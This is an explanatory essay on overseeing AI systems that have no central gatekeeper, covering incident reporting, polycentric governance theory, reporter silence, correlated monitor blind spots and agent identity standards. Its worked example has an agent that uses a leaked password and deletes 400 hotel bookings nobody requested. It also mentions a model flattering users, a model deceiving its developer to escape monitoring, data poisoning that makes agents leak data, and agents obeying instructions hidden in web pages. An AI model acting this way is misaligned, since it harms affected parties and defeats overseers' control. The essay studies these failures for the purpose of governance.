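# Oversight and escalation across decentralised AI systems with no central gatekeeper

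## What it means to oversee AI without a central gatekeeper

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring AI systems in use, noticing when one causes harm or breaks its limits, and stopping it. In some fields a single body does most of this work. A national medicines regulator, for example, decides which drugs companies may sell in its country and can order one withdrawn from sale. A body that can approve, monitor or stop every system in its field is a gatekeeper, and AI has none. Companies, universities and private individuals in many countries build, copy, alter and run AI systems, and no company or government can see or stop all of this activity. Decentralised oversight is the attempt to have these parties share the work a gatekeeper would do.

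### The parties, and what each can see and stop

The developer trains a model, the core of an AI system. The host stores the model for others to download, or runs it on its own computers and sells access. The deployer uses the model in a product or business, increasingly as an AI agent, which plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. The user gives the system its tasks. The affected party bears the consequences and may never have agreed to deal with an AI system. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

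How much a developer can see depends on how it releases the model. Customers connect to a closed model on computers that the developer or a partner controls. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), this lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules and withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up nearly all of these powers on release.

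| Party | Can see, at best | Can stop, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Requests and answers on its own servers | Any customer's access, or the model itself |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Very little after release | Its own future releases |
| Host that stores models | Uploads and download counts | Further downloads from its own site |
| Host that runs models | Activity on its own machines | Service to a customer |
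| Deployer | Its own agents' instructions, logs and tool use | Its own agents |
| User | The answers and actions on the screen | Its own use |
| Affected party | The damage | Access to its own systems |

Most parties have incomplete information about the AI systems they build on, deploy or use. A deployer can read its agent's logs and still not know why the model behaved as it did. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that a company building on someone else's model depends on that supplier's assurances about how the model behaves. Users know even less. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), they often see little of what happens upstream of the product they use.

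The affected party, at the bottom of the table, sometimes holds the only evidence. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harms that spread thinly over many people, so that discovery rests entirely on those people speaking up. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. (That figure covers one kind of service, and the humans in it were not necessarily the ones harmed.)

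### Why no gatekeeper covers them all

Open weights are the clearest reason AI has no central gatekeeper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, notes that nobody can recall them. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Anyone with a copy can retrain it or switch off the filters that came with it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites Hugging Face's August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family of models, which excludes any that people kept private.

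Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) partly on behalf of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models. They accept that after release a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source, and that a repaired version helps only where others choose to install it. They add that running and retraining the largest open models takes a great deal of computing power and skill, which for now limits how many people can misuse them. They also found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control over an AI system more likely than closed release does.

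*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, finds that self-hosted agents widen the gap in oversight. A commercial platform can give each agent on it an identity, but no one issues identities to agents that people run on their own computers, and no platform has a commercial reason to start.

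The same study describes what happens when many agents use the same public servers for tools such as market data or translation. A server's operator does not know whose agents will connect, and the agents' owners have no relationship with one another, yet one corrupted update can reach all of their agents. Carefully vetting one's own agents does not help much here.

Whatever authority remains is divided along national borders. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) compared the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no common standard for when a developer may release an advanced model openly. Sixteen months later, Tse and colleagues still knew of no risk thresholds written for open-weight models.

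Closing every model would not create a central gatekeeper. Developers of closed models have a limited view of what their customers do with the answers, and they can lose control of their own systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI identified agents from its own internal test as the source. Open models also allow more people to oversee AI, because outside researchers can examine the models directly and check their developers' claims. Researchers can do this only partly through paid access to a closed model.

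### Incidents, near misses and the six steps

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a set boundary. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when an agent tries to delete a company's database and a permission setting blocks the command. A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody directed and that compromise limits set by its operator.

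Sidhu and colleagues compare several laws and databases, which differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" events. The definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm, as does the "serious incident" category in the EU's AI Act. California's law SB 53 also requires harm, except when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The same event can therefore be reportable under one definition but not another. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

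Whatever the definition, any oversight arrangement has to perform six steps.

1. **Detect.** Somebody notices that something has gone wrong and separates it from false alarms. More sensitive monitors catch more, and also bury their human reviewers in alerts.
2. **Attribute.** Somebody establishes which system took the action, and which person or organisation stands behind it.
3. **Notify.** Those who know tell those who are at risk or who can act. Reporting to an authority is one form of this.
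4. **Escalate.** Somebody passes the report to a body with more authority, resources or reach, under a stated rule or by judgement.
5. **Contain.** Somebody stops the harm from continuing, by shutting down an agent, cancelling its passwords or withdrawing a bad tool. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity automatically once it passes a measured limit, can do this without waiting for a person.
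6. **Learn.** Investigators work out the causes, compare the event with others and change something as a result.

The order is loose. A hospital under attack will disconnect its network long before it knows who is responsible.

Reporting does not always lead to escalation. A company can file a form with a state office, and the matter can end there. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a report sits in an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. Some American state laws even obstruct escalation of the information companies report under them. Arnold and Llerena note that these laws restrict what an agency may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal AI use.

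### Arrangements among many authorities

Governance is polycentric when independent authorities act in the same field and adjust to one another, an idea associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Suppose a hosting site deletes a tampered model and announces it. In response, a cloud company searches its own machines for copies and a national cyber agency warns local businesses, although none of the three commands the others.

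Federated governance is tighter, with several organisations operating in a shared environment under rules they have all agreed to. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data.

In a fragmented arrangement, the authorities exist but do not adjust to one another. Open release is currently fragmented in that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish, and Özcan and colleagues observe that another can publish it after minimal evaluation.

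Reid and colleagues approach the matter from the side of the agents. They ask what minimum of common governance binds any two agents that meet, and distinguish three settings:

- Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent. A company whose help-desk agents hand tickets to one another is a gatekeeper within its own walls.
- Under **federated governance**, organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, with agreed rules. Each can switch off its own agents and nobody else's, while the common framework controls what passes between them.
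- In an **open environment**, agents from many owners interact and nobody governs the whole. The study advises treating every unknown agent as possibly hostile. Participants may still build polycentric governance by adopting shared standards, but it covers only those who volunteer.

A deployer can be wrong about whether it governs the whole system. A shop that builds a service agent for human customers may assume that it does, but this stops being true when a customer sends their own agent to argue about a refund.

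Agents are already present in open environments, though large companies have mostly stayed out. In the study's consultations with Australian and other firms in mid-2026, companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and some of the larger failures the study describes for open environments are based on theory and simulation. However, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were meant for unconstrained environments.

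### One case, followed through the six steps

In an invented example, company A trains a model and publishes the weights, and B runs the website that stores them. C, a small travel agency in another country, downloads a version that a hobbyist has retrained to work faster, and runs it on a rented server as an agent that collects hotel prices. One night the agent finds a leaked password, logs in to the booking system of a hotel, D, to read the prices, and deletes 400 reservations in the process. Nobody at C asked the agent to log in or delete anything, so this is a control incident.

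**Detection** is left to D, who discovers the loss on the morning the guests arrive. A receives no signal, and B's records show only one more download. C may have a log of the deletion, but the agent delivered its price list on time, so nobody has a reason to read it. If D blames a software fault, the chain can break immediately.

**Attribution** starts with the rented server's address in D's records. The server company could name its customer, but it may insist on a court order from its own country. Even if D reaches C, the cause could still lie in A's training, the hobbyist's changes, a tool the agent fetched from a public directory, or C's careless instructions. The hobbyist may have meant no harm, since retraining on ordinary data can weaken a model's safeguards. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, lists such "model adapters" among the parties that discussions of open models often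 overlook.

At **notification**, one party knows what happened and another may have the duty to report it. C knows, but has a motive to stay silent because it may owe D money. A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who report in good faith, would weaken that motive. Reporting laws for advanced models put the duty on developers like A, if A's model is large enough to be covered, but A doesn't know what happened. Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting should span the whole chain of deployment.

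D tells the police, who record a break-in at one hotel. Perhaps eleven other hotels in four countries have lost bookings to agents built on the same retrained file. Each loss is small. Escalation would require the local forces to send all twelve reports to one body. Before that, somebody would have to decide whether these are twelve incidents or one, a question Sidhu and colleagues ask about repeated failures in general.

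**Containment** is quick for C, which can switch off its agent in a minute. B can delete the retrained file and A can publish a corrected model, but the other copies keep running until their owners act. If A had kept the model closed, it could have suspended C's account and changed the model for every customer at once.

**Learning** requires one party to have C's logs, D's records and the retrained file. If C cancels its server, the logs are lost. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases record harms only after they become public, and that many failures stay undisclosed because companies worry about their reputations. In this case, the party that knows least about AI has to start the process, and most of the later steps depend on someone who lacks either the information or the motive to continue it.

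### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Whether any arrangement can repair such breaks is partly an empirical question, and the evidence comes from theory, engineering analysis and experiments. Theory can identify the conditions under which independent bodies will cooperate over a shared risk, but it does not show that the parties in AI meet them. Engineering analysis can establish that a component is feasible, such as a way to prove who runs an agent, but not whether anyone will adopt it. Experiments with groups of people or AI agents can isolate a cause, but their settings are much simpler than the real world.

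Case reports prove that an incident happened and often show who noticed it first. They mostly cover events that somebody chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to how often incidents happen. Records from reporting rules have a similar gap, because researchers can count what companies filed but seldom what they held back. Researchers can also test a proposed escalation rule by applying it to past incidents. This can expose a rule that would have missed a known disaster, but passing is weaker evidence that the rule works, because the testers already know how each incident ended. Direct observation of open models and their hosts can measure how far copies spread and how hosts respond, but only where the activity is public.

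Aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and cybersecurity have run shared reporting systems long enough to show what makes such systems last. It is harder to judge how far their experience applies to decentralised AI, because a person running a downloaded model does not hold a licence that a regulator can take away, as an airline or a nuclear plant does.

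## Theory: when independent bodies can govern a shared risk

The theory of polycentric governance began with a dispute over how to govern American metropolitan areas. An area such as Los Angeles contained many cities, counties and special districts, and reformers wanted to merge them into a single government. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought that the reformers had condemned this arrangement before studying it. They called such an area "polycentric". They thought each case had to be studied to find out whether the independent centres of decision worked as a system, which depends on whether the centres take each other into account, make agreements and have some way to settle their conflicts.

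### From city governments to fisheries

The three authors accepted that one big metropolitan government, which they called Gargantua, would suit harbours, airports and imported water. They thought it would suit street repairs badly, because a simple request might spend two or three years in its hierarchy. To find the right size for a task, they proposed a "criterion of control", under which a body's boundaries must contain the events it is trying to control. Pasadena failed this test because it suffered severe smog but governed only a small part of the area that produced it. Counties set up pollution districts, and when the counties also proved too small, the state of California took on more of the work. By the same criterion, a hospital is the right size to control what its own AI agents do, but no existing body is large enough to control every copy of an open-weight model.

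Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren also explained why neighbours cooperate on some shared problems and not on others. Towns around Los Angeles agreed to help one another fight large fires because any of them might need help next. They did not cooperate in the same way on smog, because a town that enforced clean-air rules burdened its own businesses while competitors next door faced no such burden. Each town excused its inaction by pointing to the others. AI incidents can resemble either case. A corrupted tool on a public server can hit any company that uses it, so those companies have a reason to warn each other, as the towns had a reason to fight fires together. A model that helps fraudsters mostly harms people with whom its developer and host never deal, so their incentives seem closer to those of the towns facing smog.

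Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) lists three conditions for a polycentric system to perform well. Its units must match the scale of the effects they deal with, and they need ways to cooperate on joint work and somewhere to take their conflicts. Ostrom also admitted that the 1961 article had neglected a point he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, that independent units need a general system of rules. Southern California's water suppliers had one, since state courts settled their disputes over groundwater. Bodies that oversee AI in different countries have no such court above them. Polycentricity did gain official support in the United States, where *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987), from the federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, challenged decades of advice to consolidate local governments.

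Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage. Elinor Ostrom collected cases of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries while others had collapsed, and looked for rules that the lasting ones had in common. They shared general features but no specific rules, and she set out those features as eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she described this search and reported on 33 later studies that had tested the principles. Twenty-four supported them moderately or strongly, and one strongly contradicted them. All 33 dealt with forests, pastures, irrigation or fisheries, so they provide no direct evidence about software.

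### The eight principles in an open AI ecosystem

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates the eight principles for AI's data, models and computing power. It argues that the work of hosting, documenting and maintaining open models can run out, even though copying a model does not deplete it the way fishing depletes a fish stock. The attention of the people who review alerts is scarce in the same way.

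A more serious difference is that those who break the rules may not be the ones harmed. Ostrom's communities had good reason to keep their rules because they would bear the loss themselves. Fishers who broke their own rules, for example, ended up with fewer fish. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on strangers. A company that deploys a careless agent may lose nothing if the agent harms a hotel in another country.

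**Clear boundaries** around the resource and the people entitled to use it come first on Elinor Ostrom's list. With them, people who follow the rules can expect that outsiders will not take what insiders leave. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes a governed commons, which has members and rules, from open access, where anybody can take anything. Hardin's pasture was open access, and so, for practical purposes, is an open-weight model on a public website. A licence that forbids harmful uses draws a boundary, but critics of Ostrom would ask who can defend it. Morrow and Hull studied projects funded by aid donors and found that many had clear boundaries on paper but no means of keeping outsiders out. They wanted the principle to require effective defence, and Ostrom pointed to her own findings on the importance of defending boundaries.

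Other critics thought Ostrom's requirement of clear boundaries was too strict. Many African herders use land with fuzzy, overlapping edges, and in a drought they may graze animals on a neighbouring group's pasture. Ostrom replied that a boundary can move with the seasons and still be clear to the people who use it. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly admit outsiders on special terms, provided it can identify them and turn them away, but it would still govern only what happens inside the marketplace.

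The next two principles concern fairness. **Benefits should be in proportion to what each party contributes**, since people stop following rules when others collect the gains without doing the work. A host that scans every uploaded model pays for the scanning, but everyone who downloads from it benefits, including competitors that scan nothing. The other principle is that **most of the people affected by a rule should be able to help change it**, which is rarely the case in AI. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren had described the same problem in a city that discharges its sewage onto people downstream who have no vote there.

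Ostrom's principle on **monitoring** is harder to apply to AI. In her long-lived systems, the users watch each other or appoint monitors who answer at least partly to them. This works because the people being watched also lose if monitoring fails, so they want the monitor to be good at the job. AI developers have the most to hide and often the least to lose, so a monitor that answers only to them has a conflict of interest. Keeping the purpose of Ostrom's principle therefore means changing its wording so that monitors of AI also answer to affected parties. This is hard to arrange because few affected parties belong to any organisation that could appoint a monitor.

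**Graduated sanctions** surprised Ostrom, who had studied policing and knew the theory that a penalty must outweigh the gain from an offence, because the first penalty in many successful systems is trivial. She came to see that penalty as information, from which the offender learns that somebody noticed and everyone else learns that cheats get caught. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) works through graduated sanctions for AI agents within organisations, where an employer can tell its own agents apart. A public host often can't tell its users apart, so someone who receives a warning can open a new account and become a first offender again. If the offender already has the weights, the host has no second, heavier penalty to impose. A gentle first response also assumes that the community can survive a first offence, as a fishery can survive one night's poaching, but a single deliberate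 release of a dangerous model cannot be undone.

The sixth principle is **quick and inexpensive places to settle disputes**. A marketplace can run a complaints desk, but twelve hotels in four countries have only their own countries' courts. The seventh is that **outside governments respect the users' right to organise**, and AI does comparatively well here. Companies can form coalitions and open projects can write their own licences, although competition law limits what rivals may agree.

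The eighth principle, **nested bodies**, applies to resources that are parts of larger systems. Farmers along one irrigation channel settle how to share its water, and a larger body divides the water among channels. AI oversight has lower layers in a deployer's staff, a host's abuse team and a national agency. It mostly lacks the layer above them, where someone would notice that small losses in several countries came from the same file. An open AI ecosystem clearly satisfies one of the eight principles and fails or only partly satisfies the others. A closed marketplace with verified members could satisfy most of them.

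Environmental scholars have raised two objections to the list as a whole. Cleaver, Young and others argued that Ostrom relied too heavily on people calculating their interests and gave too little weight to how a community comes to see its own situation. She replied that it still helps to break a situation into parts, as long as one studies how the parts combine. Others said that she had left out conditions that make cooperation more likely, such as small groups, active leaders, dependence on the resource and supportive government policy. She agreed that these conditions help explain whether people organise at all, but said that the principles explain which organisations last. Her answer greatly limits what the principles can do for AI, because meeting all eight would not get anybody to start organising.

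### Why observers stay silent

Even a well-designed body depends on somebody telling it what happened. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives an everyday example of how this can fail. A driver passes a broken traffic signal on a busy road, assumes another driver has already reported it, and drives on. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled situations like this as a game to explain diffused responsibility.

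Suppose *n* observers see the same incident. One report is enough to fix the problem, and the fix is worth *b* to each observer. Reporting costs the reporter *c*, which is less than *b*. An observer who reports therefore gets *b* − *c* for certain, while one who keeps quiet gets *b* if anyone else reports and nothing otherwise.

Let *q* be the chance that any one observer keeps quiet. The other *n* − 1 observers are then all quiet with probability *q*^(*n*−1), so keeping quiet is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. If reporting paid better than this, everybody would report, and then it would pay to leave the job to others. If it paid worse, nobody would report, and then it would pay to step forward. The two options balance when

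*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The probability that all *n* observers stay silent is *q*^*n*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table gives this probability for *c*/*b* = 1/5 and, in the last column, for *c*/*b* = 1/20.

| Observers | Chance that each one reports | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports | The same, if *c*/*b* is 0.05 |
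|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 20% | 4.9% |

Adding observers hardly changes the average number of reports, which stays small, but it spreads them more unevenly, so that some incidents get three reports and others none. With very many observers, the chance of silence approaches *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 in the main example. Reducing the cost of reporting therefore helps far more than recruiting observers. When there are many observers, a safe harbour that cuts the cost of a report to a quarter also cuts the chance of silence to about a quarter.

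The game also has *n* solutions in which exactly one observer reports and the rest rely on it, as Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it*. These are the efficient outcomes, but strangers who decide at the same moment have no way to choose among them. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can talk freely. In practice, a rule can replace this discussion by naming in advance who reports, for example the host of the server on which an agent ran.

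Laboratory groups often do better than the formula predicts. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer. The assumptions matter more for AI. Diekmann assumes that every observer gains from a report. An observer that would lose more by reporting than it could ever gain, such as the travel agency whose agent deleted a hotel's bookings, will stay silent whether it is alone or one of a hundred. The game also assumes that one report is enough. If an authority needs several reports to recognise a pattern, it is less likely to receive enough of them.

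### What many monitors can and cannot see

Decentralised oversight usually rests on the hope that one monitor will catch what another misses. If five weak monitors each catch 30 of 100 incidents, and their misses are unrelated, an incident escapes all five with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. Together they would catch about 83 of the 100.

Now suppose that none of the five monitors can detect 40 of the 100 incidents, perhaps because they all use the same AI model or read the same type of log. Each monitor catches half of the other 60, so its individual total is still 30. Together they catch 60 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 58, and adding more monitors like them cannot raise the total above 60.

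The people running the five monitors could not discover this by comparing their records. Each monitor's list would share about half its incidents with each of the other lists, which is also what they would see if there were only 60 incidents and each monitor independently caught half of them. They would reasonably conclude that the monitors had together caught 97% of all incidents, when the true figure was 58%. They could discover the error only through incidents identified some other way, such as from a customer's complaint or a test that an auditor planted. A sixth monitor of the same type would add about one incident to the total, while one that caught a random 30% of all incidents, including those the first five could not detect, would add about 13.

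Formal independence does not guarantee this sort of difference. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) distinguishes having many centres from having centres that behave differently, and warns that bodies run by language models may respond alike because the models do. It does not establish whether centres that use the same model make correlated decisions. Cooperation can also narrow what a group of bodies sees or tries. The local officials whom Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren described avoided conflict by negotiating common professional standards, which limited the variety of things they tried. A common format for AI incident reports would make the reports much easier to combine, but everyone who used it would overlook whatever it had no field for.

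### The dispute over a central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of treaties to examine whether a single international institution would govern AI better than separate bodies, and reached a mixed conclusion. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental governance is spread across hundreds of overlapping agreements.

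Their main argument for a central body is that it can be powerful. The WTO's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. This also shows that a strong central body can constrain other institutions. Their first argument against a central body is that it is slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a round of tariff cuts; the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations weak so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The countries that lead in AI are among those most likely to resist strict global rules, so negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice.

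Supporters of several smaller bodies argue first that such bodies can experiment. From 1954, new cities near Los Angeles could buy policing from the county or choose another supplier, and compare the results. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought this kind of competition healthy as long as the effects stayed within each city. By the same standard, countries can safely try different reporting forms or deadlines for AI, but not lax rules for releasing models, because the effects would reach every other country.

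Local knowledge is another advantage. Farmers know when the water is low, and Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), drew on large studies of Nepalese irrigation and of forests to challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users. Distant authorities can fail even to make local people aware of a protected area. In one survey near a Guatemalan nature reserve, almost 80% of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. A hospital will know better than any world body which of its AI agents' errors could hurt a patient, but it will need the developer's help to learn why the model made them.

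Capture occurs when an industry comes to control the body that should oversee it. With a single institution, lobbyists have only one body to influence. But Cihon and colleagues add that powerful players can afford to send people to every forum while small ones cannot, so having many bodies may also favour the powerful.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make the argument against a single body more precise. Suppose *m* members, one of whom is in charge, share a fixed cost of 1 equally. If a member leaves, each remaining member's share rises by 1/(*m*(*m*−1)). That increase is 1/6 in a group of three but only 1/870 in a group of 30, so the leader of a large group loses almost nothing by cheating someone who then leaves. In their worked example, a group needs at least three members to be worth joining and at most seven for the threat of departure to deter its leader from cheating. Thirty parties would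 then need at least five groups. The result assumes that nobody replaces the member who left, and some of the AI agents in their simulations exploited members because they expected replacements. One customer's departure would also do little to restrain a dominant AI developer or host.

Critics of polycentric arrangements have five main complaints.

The most obvious problem is forum shopping, in which parties choose whichever authority suits them. A developer, for example, could publish from the country with the fewest rules. Cihon and colleagues reply that forum shopping can also be useful. They cite the view that a climate partnership led by the United States helped get around deadlock in the UN talks by obtaining non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. This reply is sound where the second forum adds an obligation, but it does not address parties who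 choose a forum to avoid obligations.

Duplicated effort is a familiar complaint in environmental policy, where lawyers speak of "treaty congestion". Each agreement has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer countries struggle to keep up. Vincent Ostrom answered a similar complaint about American police forces by pointing out that the FBI does not simply repeat the work of local police. The arithmetic of monitors supports his point for detection, where a second check is useful if it differs from the first, but it does not justify requiring five reports on the same incident.

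Bodies can also contradict each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of replacement chemicals called HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. No authority oversaw both the ozone and climate treaties. Separate regimes can still correct themselves, but governments took nearly three decades to resolve this conflict by amending the Protocol.

Complaints about unclear accountability have grown since 2020. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) describe AI policy as an incoherent patchwork, in which privacy, product safety and competition law each cover a piece and there is no common account of who is responsible. They propose a federal structure with checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and AI systems, rather than a single regulator. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026)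 proposes a simpler remedy, in which developers test, deployers monitor locally, regulators enforce and the public criticises. In an older reply to the complaint, Vincent Ostrom's essay *The Eclipse of Federalism* disputes Woodrow Wilson's claim that dividing authority makes it irresponsible. Ostrom cites Thomas Hobbes, for whom a sole ruler stands above the law and answers to nobody. This is a fair point about tyranny, but a hotel owner still wouldn't know whom to call. A list of duties helps with that only if it also specifies who takes over when someone fails to perform one.

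The history of Los Angeles supports both sides of the argument about unequal power. The city built the region's first great aqueduct and made its neighbours give up their independence in exchange for water. This caused so much resentment that the next aqueduct, from the Colorado River, needed consent, and a coalition of cities built it through a new joint district. The weaker towns could block the city's next project, but small deployers have no comparable power over the companies that control advanced chips and models. Garrido-Merchán lists this computing bottleneck among the main limits on any AI commons.

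The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could do good, but that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they wanted someone to monitor whether the fragmented institutions were organising themselves. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren conceded in a footnote that rivalry or collusion among local governments might require some central decision-making for the whole area. Under the criterion of control, many local bodies should handle detection and the first steps of containment, but matching reports across borders requires at least one body that can receive them all. That body would not need the power to approve or stop a system, so it would not have to be a gatekeeper.

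### Failures to look for

If the theory is right, decentralised oversight of AI should fail in particular ways, and evidence could show that it doesn't.

1. Where several parties see an incident and no rule says who must report it, silence is at least as common with many observers as with few. The prediction is wrong if reporting rises steadily with the number of observers, or if naming a reporter makes no difference.
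2. Separate monitors miss the same incidents, and complaints and planted tests keep revealing events that none of them caught. If instead one monitor usually catches what the others overlook, their blind spots are not shared.
3. When one host removes a model or bans a user, the activity moves elsewhere at about the same volume. A lasting fall in total use would count against this.
4. Developers of risky systems choose the most lenient country or host. They would have to stay put when rules tighten, or the lenient places would have to copy the strict ones, for this to be false.
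5. Reports about a single fault sit in different offices until it is too late to contain it. Against this would be cases in which bodies with no common superior matched their reports in time.
6. Each body declines to take costly action that mainly benefits outsiders, and cites the inaction of others. A body that acts alone and keeps it up for years would be a counterexample.
7. For similar offences, large developers receive milder penalties than small ones. Equal treatment in a published record of sanctions would refute this.
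8. Bodies that depend on each other's goodwill keep their disagreements and their members' failures private. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren saw this tendency among local governments that wanted to avoid intervention from above. Joint bodies that regularly publish damaging findings about their own members would prove the prediction wrong.

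## Engineering analysis: the parts a shared oversight system needs

To act on a shared risk, independent bodies need to know whose agent did what, and they need a way to get that information to someone who can stop the agent. Engineers have designed most of the parts for this. Reid and colleagues find that many of these parts already exist as written standards, but that nobody runs the shared services needed to use them in open environments. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a controlled market for AI agents built from many of the same parts. Open environments lack the market's entry rules and anyone to enforce them, so a part that works in the market may be of little use outside it.

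This kind of analysis shows what could work and what could go wrong, but not how often either happens. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers poisoned a small part of a model's training data, and the resulting agents leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time. That figure measures how often the attack succeeded in a laboratory and doesn't show how many people attempt it elsewhere.

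### Identifiers and credentials

An agent needs an identifier that nobody else can use. The usual method uses a pair of linked numbers called keys, a private one that the agent's operator keeps secret and a public one that the operator publishes. The agent signs its messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. These checks can show that two messages came from a holder of the same private key, but a stranger still doesn't know who the holder is.

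A verifiable credential supplies the missing information. It is a short statement, such as "the holder of this key is a booking agent run by travel agency C", that an issuer signs with its own key. A hotel that trusts the issuer can check the signature without contacting anyone, and any change to the wording makes the check fail. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) combines such credentials with a naming service that lets agents find one another.

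South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, finds that existing login standards serve simple agents well when one organisation controls both the agents and their tools. Payment networks have also made progress in identifying agents. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase.

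Problems start between organisations, because the agent identity systems sold by Microsoft, Okta and others work together poorly. South also criticises the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to outside tools, for letting any program register itself automatically. This created large numbers of programs with no link to a person or company. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST, the American standards agency, that current practice frequently violates basic security principles. One reason, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), is that companies designed their identity systems for staff and stable software. These systems check a user once per session, but an agent's behaviour can change within minutes.

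A credential shows who holds a key, but not how the holder is behaving. An agent that has begun to follow instructions hidden in a malicious web page still signs with the right key. Other agents need no credential, because they operate a web browser as a person would, clicking buttons in the user's account, and so look like the user to the website. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that the web-security company Cloudflare is helping to develop, would have such agents sign their requests to websites, but an operator who wants to go unnoticed can omit the signature.

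### Binding an agent to a responsible person

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The method uses three digital documents called tokens.

1. The user logs in with an identity provider such as Google, which issues a token that identifies the user.
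2. The user registers the agent with the same provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

A website checks that the three match before it lets the agent in, and can then identify both the agent and the person in its records. Today, services often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it, according to South's white paper.

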